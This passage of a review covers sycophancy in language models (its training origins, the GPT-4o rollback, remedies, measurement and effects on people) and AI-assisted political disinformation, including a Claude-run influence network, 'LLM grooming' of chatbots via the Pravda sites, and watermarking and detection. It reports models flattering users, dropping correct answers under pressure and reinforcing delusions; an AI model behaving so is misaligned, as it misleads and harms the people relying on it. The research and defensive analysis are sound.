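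*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the largest of these studies, covers 741 saved versions from 30 lines of open models. Both kinds of yielding were usually present before developers turned the base model into an assistant, and later training raised or lowered the average. The apparent conflict with Yao and colleagues may reflect a difference between the experiments. Yao and colleagues challenged the models' own answers, mostly to factual questions, whereas Huang and Cai supplied the model's first verdict on a moral story. A model may give up a verdict more readily if it would never have reached that verdict itself.

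The category "base model" is also not clear-cut, because pretraining can include instruction-style material. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra tendency to drop a verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after such material entered the late stages of pretraining.

The later stages of training still affect which questions a model is sycophantic on. Two models built on the same base can be about equally sycophantic on average but give in to users on different questions. For Tülu-3 8B, the version saved after preference training predicted most of the questions on which the model gave in, but another model trained from the same base predicted few of them. A developer therefore can't rely on somebody else's test of a related model.

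All this evidence comes from open models, many of them small, because large commercial developers do not publish every stage of their training. It fits the amplification theory better than the simple explanation that raters taught models to flatter. Models pick up a tendency to agree from text and example conversations, and preference training strengthens or weakens it, depending on the rewards.

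### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how much changing the rewards can matter. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs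 data is a likely but unproven cause.

Before release, OpenAI's standard sets of test questions showed no cause for concern, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were not looking for sycophancy specifically, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and released the model. The user trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged.

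By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the withdrawn update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

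### Training remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to train the model on synthetic conversations in which it keeps a correct answer under pressure. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic used synthetic data to roughly halve the sycophancy of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview in conversations about relationships, and that the improvement carried over to other subjects. The figure comes from Anthropic itself, and Ye and colleagues call for independent evaluation of such claims.

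Another remedy is to correct the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia subtract a penalty, λ, whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a λ of 0.41 exactly cancels the raters' preference, and the model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. This changes the result of preference training less than any other way to stop agreement rising. But it only prevents an increase, so a starting model that already agrees too often, as the base models in the table did, will continue to do so.

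The penalty also requires a program that detects agreement and some way of knowing which beliefs are false. If the detector misses cases where the model agrees by presenting evidence selectively, training may teach the model to agree in that way.

Many developers now use models as raters, and they can rewrite those models' instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with versions whose instructions suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, the emphasis had raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Rewriting the instructions is easy, but it probably won't solve the problem alone.

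The main drawback of reducing sycophancy is stubbornness. In a comparison by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, models received suggestions, half of them correct and half wrong. Claude Opus 5 accepted far fewer of the user's suggestions than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also accepted far fewer when the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable (27% against 98%). Telling a model not to be sycophantic also made it less willing to accept suggestions from reliable sources.

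The same trade-off appeared in two small open models. Setting 1,000 of their billions of internal numbers to zero reduced sycophancy and left their general abilities largely intact, but made them less likely to accept valid corrections. Neither experiment involved retraining a model, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad expect that targeted training will be needed to separate the two behaviours. In the meantime, a developer that reports a drop in yielding should also report how often the model still accepts valid corrections.

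Reducing sycophancy may also make a model less warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Ye and colleagues, found that training models to be warmer made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability. This doesn't mean a less sycophantic model has to be cold, but a developer who simply penalises supportive language could remove appropriate comfort along with the flattery. Agreement and praise also seem to depend on separable processes inside models, so fixing one may not fix the other.

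### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a beginner shows a chatbot her first poem and says she is proud of it. Calling it a lovely start is encouragement, and few people would want anything harsher. Telling her that it is ready for a leading magazine, when it isn't, is unwarranted praise. An answer that praises the two good lines and doesn't mention the rest is harder to classify. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues rated this kind of indirect behaviour close to neutral. Under the three conditions of Li, Barry and colleagues, whether it is sycophantic would depend on what she needs from the answer. If she only wants to share the poem, the omission does her little harm, but if she has asked whether to submit it, the chatbot has left out what she needed to know.

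Papers disagree about whether a chatbot is sycophantic when it gives way to an expert who is right. For example, a pharmacist correctly tells the chatbot that a maximum dose is 400 mg, not 200 mg, and the chatbot changes its answer. SycEval would call this "progressive" sycophancy because the model moved from a wrong answer to a correct one, whereas Ye and colleagues' survey counts such a change as non-sycophantic. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad judge an update by the evidence available at the time, not by whether it turns out to be correct. If the chatbot checks the leaflet and finds 400 mg, it has good reason to change its answer. If it gives way merely because somebody objected, the answer is right this time, but the chatbot may also give way to someone who is wrong.

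The chatbot usually can't verify that the user is a pharmacist, though a hospital system with staff logins could. Models also don't seem to respond sensibly to such claims. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on 42,000 factual questions. Claiming expertise changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. The most damaging wording presented a wrong answer as something "we think", which implies that the model already shares the view but gives no evidence for it. Accuracy was 29 points lower with this wording than when the user gave no opinion.

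An assessor can look for sycophancy on a contested moral question even though there may be no agreed answer to check. Suppose a user says that eating meat is wrong and the chatbot agrees. The assessor can't tell from that conversation alone whether the chatbot is sycophantic or one-sided, but she can ask again as a user who thinks that eating meat is fine. If the chatbot agrees with both, its verdict depends on the user. If it says both times that eating meat is wrong, it may be one-sided, which could be a fault, but it isn't being sycophantic. Helping each user write a speech for her own side is a different case, because the chatbot is doing a task and not giving a verdict.

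## Measuring sycophancy and its effects on people

The usual test of sycophancy is the flip test. The tester asks a model a question, objects to the answer without giving evidence (for example, "I don't think that's right"), and asks again. The tester then reports the flip rate, the share of answers that changed.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. After the objection, it changes 120 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 50 wrong ones. Its flip rate is 17% (170 of 1,000). It has corrected 25% of its wrong answers (50 of 200) and changed only 15% of its right ones (120 of 800), but its accuracy still falls from 80% to 73% because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones. Another model that also started with 800 right answers could change 20 of them to wrong ones and correct 150 wrong ones. Its flip rate would also be 17%, but its accuracy would rise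 to 93%.

Some answers would change even if nobody objected, because a model picks its words partly by chance. A careful tester therefore also asks each question again without objecting. If 40 of the 1,000 answers change without an objection, the objection accounts for about 13 of the 17 percentage points.

### What one flip rate conceals

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, included this kind of control in a test of eleven commercial models. They took conversations in which a model had already given an answer, added one line from the user, and asked the model to answer again. In the control, they deleted the user's line and kept everything else the same. They did this about 760,000 times.

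Many of the questions were short stories about everyday conduct, and the model had to say whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. In one story, the narrator cleaned an open wound with water. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable 21 times out of 21. It changed its answer to "wrong" when the user said, fairly confidently, that the action was wrong.

Models that change their answers in response to an opinion do not necessarily do so when challenged. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of statement added to the flip rate.

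| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers under either kind of pressure. Across ten models, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so a model's rank on one is practically useless for predicting its rank on the other. A company that tests models only by asking "Are you sure?" could easily pick the one that agrees most readily with its customers' opinions.

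The same model can also score high or low on sycophancy depending on how hard the tester's questions are. On ten stories where Sonnet 5 was itself close to undecided, the user's opinion raised the flip rate by 91.7 points, compared with 17.5 points on stories where it had always given the same verdict.

The form of the answer also affects measurements of sycophancy. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or a no, pressure often pushed models towards "no", whether the question was "Was the action wrong?" or "Was it acceptable?". A tester who used only one wording would mistake some of this drift for a change of moral verdict.

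On arithmetic problems, Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to at least 70% under most of the polite objections, and more than four in five of those replies ended up correct. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user stated an opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. An ordinary flip rate would count both models' changed answers as sycophancy, although Sonnet 4.6 was mostly doing what a user would want.

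A low flip rate can also mean that a model is failing to correct an error. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a step-by-step calculation containing an error, it stuck to the wrong answer more firmly when challenged than when they gave it only the wrong figure.

### Tests without an answer key

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face", or the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. Questions about difficult colleagues or failing marriages have no list of correct answers, so for general advice their baseline is people's answers to the same questions.

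*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, compares eight models' answers to 3,027 personal questions with answers people had already given. GPT-4o marked both sets of answers for particular behaviours. The models reassured the user emotionally in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for people. They used indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%. Three annotators checked samples of the marking, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority view more than 83% of the time. The published version covers eleven models and reports an average gap of 45 percentage points between models and people.

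The researchers acknowledge that the human answers are a reference point, not a standard of good advice. Strangers on the internet can be brusque. When one woman asked about a boyfriend she no longer trusted, the human answer began by telling her to end the relationship. A chatbot that offered sympathy as rarely as these people did might well be too cold.

Another part of *ELEPHANT* compares a model's answers to the two sides of a conflict, as in the example of the two users who disagree about eating meat, so it doesn't need human advice as a baseline. The researchers took conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and readers vote on the answer, and presented each one to the models from both sides. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. The test still relies partly on human judgement,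 because the forum's votes helped to select conflicts in which one side was to blame.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems to someone reading a conversation with it. Its developers asked 877 people in three samples to read a conversation and rate the chatbot, and settled on eight statements, such as "Showed excessive flattery." They tested the scale on two kinds of chatbot, one told to agree and flatter and the other told to challenge the user. On a scale from 1 to 5, the flattering kind scored 4.09 and the challenging kind 2.70 in one sample, and 3.94 and 2.92 in the next.

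The baseline is thus a chatbot at the other extreme. The scale can tell the two apart, but it has no threshold above which an ordinary chatbot counts as too sycophantic. It also has no item on whether the agreement was warranted, so a chatbot can score as high for agreement when the user is right as when the user is wrong.

AI raters can apply the scale far more cheaply than people can, but their scores are not interchangeable with human scores. On a larger set of the same kind of conversations, GPT-4 gave the two chatbots average scores of 4.91 and 2.62, a much wider gap than in the human readers' scores.

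### Scores in the app and through the API

Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets a developer's program send it questions directly. Most people use an app or website, where the company adds its own instructions and other features. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put the same forum posts to four models both ways. They measured how often the models validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's framing, or sided with both parties to a conflict. The following rates combine these four behaviours.

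| Model | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four were more sycophantic in the app, which is the version the public sees, than through the API. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app because of one behaviour. It told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 43.0% of conflicts in the app, compared with 82.3% through the API. Klem and Peters suggest several explanations, but they can't tell from their experiment which feature of the apps causes the difference.

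These percentages don't measure the share of users whom a chatbot misled. Softened criticism may just be politeness, and the posts for three of the behaviours came only from people whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong. At least three of the models also had successors by the time the study appeared. The difference between app and API is probably the more lasting result. The pharmacy chain, for example, would connect its chatbot through an API and add its own instructions, so neither column would describe that chatbot, and the chain would have to test the finished version.

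### Affirmation, apologies and trust

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how often models endorse users' actions and how this affects people. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of messages.

On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and models did so 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

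The paper's headline claim is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points. On the general questions, models endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice the human rate of about 39%. The human rate for the forum posts is zero because the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned.

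The rates also leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to general questions were counted. The 87% therefore describes only answers that took a side, and a user asking for advice would often get an answer that took no side.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict in which forum readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI answer that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the approving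 version differed from the disapproving one.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest but still clear in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their messages, compared with 50% for those who had received approval.

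People nevertheless preferred the approving AI. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted its competence and integrity more. In the live chats, they were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor being told that the answer came from an AI changed how right they felt, although they trusted the answer less when they believed it came from an AI. A label saying "written by AI" is therefore unlikely to protect people from this effect.

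The main weakness of the study by Cheng and colleagues is that it had no neutral condition. The difference of 0.49 points might have arisen because approval made people stubborn, because criticism made them contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral chatbot is hard to build because participants often took neutral answers as approval. They also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether anybody later apologised.

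### Three weeks of agreeable advice

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot by having a model remove approving language from its answers. Their largest experiment assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

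At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference was small (0.20 standard deviations), and satisfaction was not among the study's four main outcomes. The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on three of those outcomes, which were how well people felt others understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how favourably they compared themselves with others. It did have a significant effect on the fourth, as people with the sycophantic chatbot were 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to treating it as equal to friends and family as a source of advice. They did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different.

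The fall in satisfaction is plausible but needs to be replicated in a study where it is a main outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends, because dissatisfaction was associated with feeling almost as well understood by the AI as by humans. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take slightly more effort.

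In another experiment, with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used a neutral chatbot, and they were no worse at seeing the other side. This doesn't contradict the results in *Science*, because blaming someone else isn't the same as feeling in the right. But the null result makes it more likely that some of the effect in *Science* came from the disapproving AI.

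### Decisions about money and policy

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether an agreeable chatbot moves people further in the direction they already lean. Each of the 1,510 participants did ten of 30 decision problems, most of them standard in economics. The problems included how much money to give a stranger, how much to invest in shares, and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices.

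Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone. Others first spent about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one that the researchers had told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. Without a chatbot, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and talking to the ordinary chatbot cut this gap by about 0.22. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

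This is probably because 38% of the arguments still went against the participant, who might not have thought of them alone. The chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate on problems with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users know chatbots are agreeable and discount the agreement while keeping the information. This fits their finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved together more than those who used it less.

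The benefit of the conversation more or less disappeared when the chatbot was extra agreeable. With this version, 77% of the arguments supported the participant, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The chatbot didn't make people more extreme than they would have been alone. Participants found it slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one.

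The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to see how typical their chatbots were. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance has not grown since 2024. The Stanford retest did find that a different behaviour, praise that follows the user's preference, had increased.

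### Do the experiments agree?

In these studies, a more sycophantic chatbot was worse for people's judgement than a less sycophantic one, at least in the short run. In the *Science* experiments, people were surer of themselves after the chatbot approved than after it disapproved. In the economic problems, extra agreement from the chatbot eliminated most of the shift away from people's initial leanings.

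These studies don't establish whether an ordinary sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot. It apparently isn't for the economic problems, but the question is open for quarrels because Cheng and colleagues did not include people who thought about their conflict without AI. There is some reason to expect a worse result for quarrels, since a chatbot can give an investor new information about shares but receives only one side's account of an argument between friends. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral problems and the rest. Adding a group without a chatbot to the live-chat experiment would do more to settle this than another flip test.

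Three results on what people want would make sense together if people like a fair amount of agreement and current chatbots already supply it. Participants in the *Science* study preferred approval to disapproval. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. In the economic problems, however, people slightly disliked additional sycophancy. If this explanation is right, companies would have little commercial reason to make their models either more or less sycophantic.

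### Delusions and self-harm

The worst reported harms involve people who were already unwell or became so while using a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues mention incidents linking sycophancy to delusions, self-harm and suicide, citing reports that include journalism and a lawsuit. A chat log from such a case can be strong evidence about one conversation. If a chatbot in the log assures a delusional man that his neighbours are spying on him, it clearly reinforced his delusion, but it is much harder to know whether he would have become just as ill without it.

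Cases also can't show how common the harm is. Suppose one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, with or without AI. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 people a year, many of whom would have discussed their beliefs with a chatbot. Journalists and doctors could find hundreds of disturbing logs even if chatbots had no effect on the number of episodes. But if chatbots raised the number by 5%, there would be 10,000 additional episodes a year, and the published cases might look much the same. (All these figures are invented except the billion, which is roughly ChatGPT's weekly audience in 2026 according to Conlon and Schwardmann.)

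Surveys include more people but have trouble separating cause from effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite some in which people who often have personal conversations with AI report more anxiety and depression. The chatbot may be making them feel worse, or people who already feel bad may be turning to it for company.

The experiments are also too small and short to measure a frequency. At the invented rate above, about 0.02 first episodes would be expected among 1,364 people in three weeks. Researchers also couldn't ethically assign people with psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with everything. Both Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues found that personality and other traits made little difference to most of their results, and the *Science* paper infers that almost anyone can be susceptible. That inference is reasonable for mild effects such as reluctance to apologise, but the results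 don't show that everyone has a similar risk of delusion.

Some researchers avoid the ethical problem by having a model play the user. Klem and Peters describe an audit by Kirgis and colleagues that ran 20-turn conversations in 14 scenarios, some of them high-risk, and scored the replies for behaviours including sycophancy, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. Through the API, the average intensity of sycophancy was 1.98 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for GPT-5, which has since been superseded. An audit like this measures the hazard, but not how many real users have such conversations or what happens to them.

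To make that estimate, somebody would have to count the relevant conversations in real chat logs and follow up the people involved, along with a comparison group of similar people who don't use chatbots. Companies hold the logs, but health services are more likely to know who became ill, so neither could do this alone.

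## False political content: what counts and how it is traced

Hallucination and sycophancy are faults in the model's answer, but a model that produces deliberate false political content may have done exactly what somebody asked. An assessor therefore has to examine that person's purpose as well as the output.

AI-made disinformation has five parts: an actor, an intention to deceive, false or misleading content, distribution to an audience, and a political target such as an election or a public policy. AI must also have helped to make or spread the content. A campaign worker meets these conditions if he uses an image generator to make a picture of a rival candidate taking a bribe and posts it as a genuine photograph. If he deletes the picture instead of posting it, it does not count because it never reaches an audience. Using a fake photograph of a doctor to sell pills is fraud, but it does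 not count either because it has no political target.

The definition does not depend on what happens after distribution, so a fake that fools nobody still counts. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the use of AI to make election material from the initial harm, when voters come to hold false beliefs, and from the eventual impact, such as political instability. This distinction is useful because different people hold the evidence for each stage. An AI company can see what its customers asked for but rarely knows what voters believed afterwards.

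### What the definition leaves out

If a chatbot gives a wrong polling date and nobody meant it to, the answer is a hallucination. It becomes material for disinformation only when somebody who knows the right date spreads the wrong one.

A satirist makes false content about politicians on purpose, but expects the audience to recognise it as false. If somebody posts a sketch from a comedy programme as news, the post is disinformation, even though the original sketch is still satire.

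Labelled adverts are harder to classify, because a label can disclose that footage is fake while the advert still misleads in another way. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported that the campaign arm of the Republicans in the US Senate had released a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, saying "Every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this to a news website during a government shutdown, and a small label disclosed that AI had made the footage. A viewer who reads the label knows that the footage isn't real but may still misunderstand what Schumer meant, because he had been talking about how his party's arguments on health care were going.

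Persuading people with true statements is ordinary politics, unless the statements create a false impression. If burglaries in a village rose from two to four, a leaflet saying that burglary has doubled is accurate, but it could easily make readers think the village is dangerous. The word "misleading" in the definition covers the leaflet if its author wanted readers to think that, though two careful assessors could disagree about whether he did.

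Some classifications don't sort false political content by intention. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) lists electoral misinformation separately from malicious interference, but puts personalised propaganda under electoral misinformation, although propaganda is usually deliberate.

### An influence service that used Claude

Anthropic's April 2025 threat report *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* describes a commercial influence service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for clients with interests in several countries. The accounts posted about subjects such as European energy security, the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, and Kenyan politicians.

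People ran the business and set the political aims. Claude wrote comments in each invented person's voice and language, as well as prompts for image generators. It also decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, which a human employee would once have decided one post at a time.

According to Anthropic, the accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The operators seemed to prefer a long-term presence with moderate opinions to sudden popularity. The number of interactions is a poor measure of influence because it doesn't include how many people noticed a comment or changed their minds.

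Anthropic found the operation using classifiers, which flag potentially harmful requests to Claude, and tools that summarise large numbers of conversations so that investigators can look for patterns. It then banned the accounts. Anthropic thought the operation resembled the work of states but did not confirm that any state was behind it.

A fact-checker would have had trouble with this operation because many of the comments were opinions. The clearest falsehood was the identity of the speaker. A comment praising a politician, apparently from a Kenyan voter, was generated by a model for a paying client. The definition of "false content" has to include false identities to cover this case.

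The case also shows why AI companies have unusually good evidence of intention. A social network sees only the finished comment, whereas the company running the model may also see the instructions to invent its supposed author. But threat reports are a poor guide to how common such operations are, because they include only those that a company caught and chose to report. An operator who runs a downloaded model on his own computers also leaves no conversations for the developer to examine.

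### Articles that chatbots repeat

An operation can also reach people through a chatbot it doesn't run. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, so researchers suspected that the articles were meant for AI systems to pick up. If enough copies of a false story are online, one may enter a model's training text or appear when a chatbot searches the web. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

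In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and sells its data to AI developers, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. One was that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social media platform in Ukraine. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about each claim three times, once as an innocent user, once with a leading question, and once as someone trying to produce false content. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

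Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result in *LLM grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. In 416 answers from four chatbots, only 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly with a warning that the claims were disputed. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. They also proposed a simpler explanation, that chatbots cite these sites when hardly anyone else has written about a subject, a gap they call a data void.

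Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a user who wanted false content. If chatbots had complied with all 150 of those and answered the other 300 correctly, the rate would still have been 33%. The real results were surely more mixed, but the headline figure combines cases where a chatbot misled an innocent user with cases where it obeyed a dishonest one. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, also found that wording mattered. Chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in just over a tenth of answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine, and in about a quarter of answers to malicious ones.

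The 33% and 5% figures don't measure how often ordinary users get Russian disinformation, because neither test sampled the questions users ask. The chatbots in all three tests are also more than a year old. A tester could find out whether the false articles are in a model's training data by asking the same questions with web search turned off. If the false answers disappear, the problem is in the search results, and the developer can fix it by excluding the sites. If they persist, the developer has to change the model. To test the data-void explanation, the tester could check whether errors become rarer after reliable news sites cover the claim.

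The network's article is disinformation, whereas the chatbot's false answer to an innocent user is a hallucination, even if it summarises its source perfectly.

### Signed records

An investigator who has only a picture, recording or text can use several tools to trace its origin. Bernardi and colleagues class provenance records and detectors as defences, meaning measures that make a fake less likely to mislead voters after someone has made it with AI.

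C2PA is a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies for attaching a signed record to a file. When a camera or image generator that supports it saves a picture, it records how it made the picture and calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate and recalculate the hash. If somebody later edits the picture, suitable software can add another signed entry describing the edit.

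A valid record proves that the holder of a certain key signed those statements and that the file has not changed since. The picture can still mislead, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene. The system also relies on secure signing devices. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign a picture it had not taken.

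A missing record proves almost nothing. Most genuine pictures have never had one, and anyone can remove one by taking a screenshot.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. For text, a simple version uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into two random halves before each token, and makes the model slightly more likely to pick from the favoured half. In a text of *n* tokens without the watermark, about *n*/2 should be favoured ones. The checker calculates how far the actual number exceeds this, in standard deviations:

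*z* = (favoured tokens − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n* ÷ 2)

A watermark can identify an article with near certainty but can't reliably identify a one-line comment. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, *z* is 4.2, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in 50,000. If 13 of 20 tokens are favoured, the share is the same, but *z* is only 1.3, and the probability is about 13%.

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, uses a more elaborate method for text, in which candidate tokens compete in several rounds and the key influences which one wins. It also marks pictures, sound and video. Dathathri and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that in a trial on about 20 million Gemini answers, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that concerns about watermarks spoiling the writing came up again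 in 2026, when Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected those concerns.

A positive result shows that a particular company's system probably produced the content, but not who used the system or why. A negative result shows only that the checker didn't find that system's watermark. The text may come from another model, or somebody may have weakened the watermark by translating or rewriting the text. Watermarks are also harder to embed in text where the model has few words to choose from. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", a model can't choose a different city to suit the watermark.

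### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a model that looks for traces of AI generation, such as unnatural textures in a picture. It doesn't need a record or a watermark, so it is the only one of these tools that might work on content from an operator who avoids marking. But its result is a probability, and, as with the alarms for cascading errors, how likely an alarm is to be correct depends on how common synthetic content is.

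Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. An election office applies it to 10,000 pictures, of which 1% are synthetic. It flags 95 of the 100 synthetic pictures and 198 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or 32%, are correct. In general:

share of alarms that are correct = (*b* × 0.95) ÷ (*b* × 0.95 + (1 − *b*) × 0.02)

Here *b* is the share of items that are synthetic.

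| Synthetic share of 10,000 items | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

The same detector is therefore much more informative when it checks pictures that somebody already suspects than when it scans everything on a social network. An office that removed all the flagged pictures in the first row would take down two real ones for each fake. It could sensibly use the flags to choose which 293 pictures a person should examine. The figures also assume that the detector performs as well on pictures from new generators as on those in its tests, and it may not.

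No tracing tool checks whether a political claim is true. An old photograph of a riot, posted as if it showed yesterday's election, could have a valid signature and no trace of AI. A detector might correctly flag a candidate's honest speech because her staff used AI to dub it into another language in her own voice.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

EU law now requires some of this marking. Article 50 of the AI Act distinguishes providers, who supply an AI system, from deployers, who use one other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, pictures, sound and video in a machine-readable form. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

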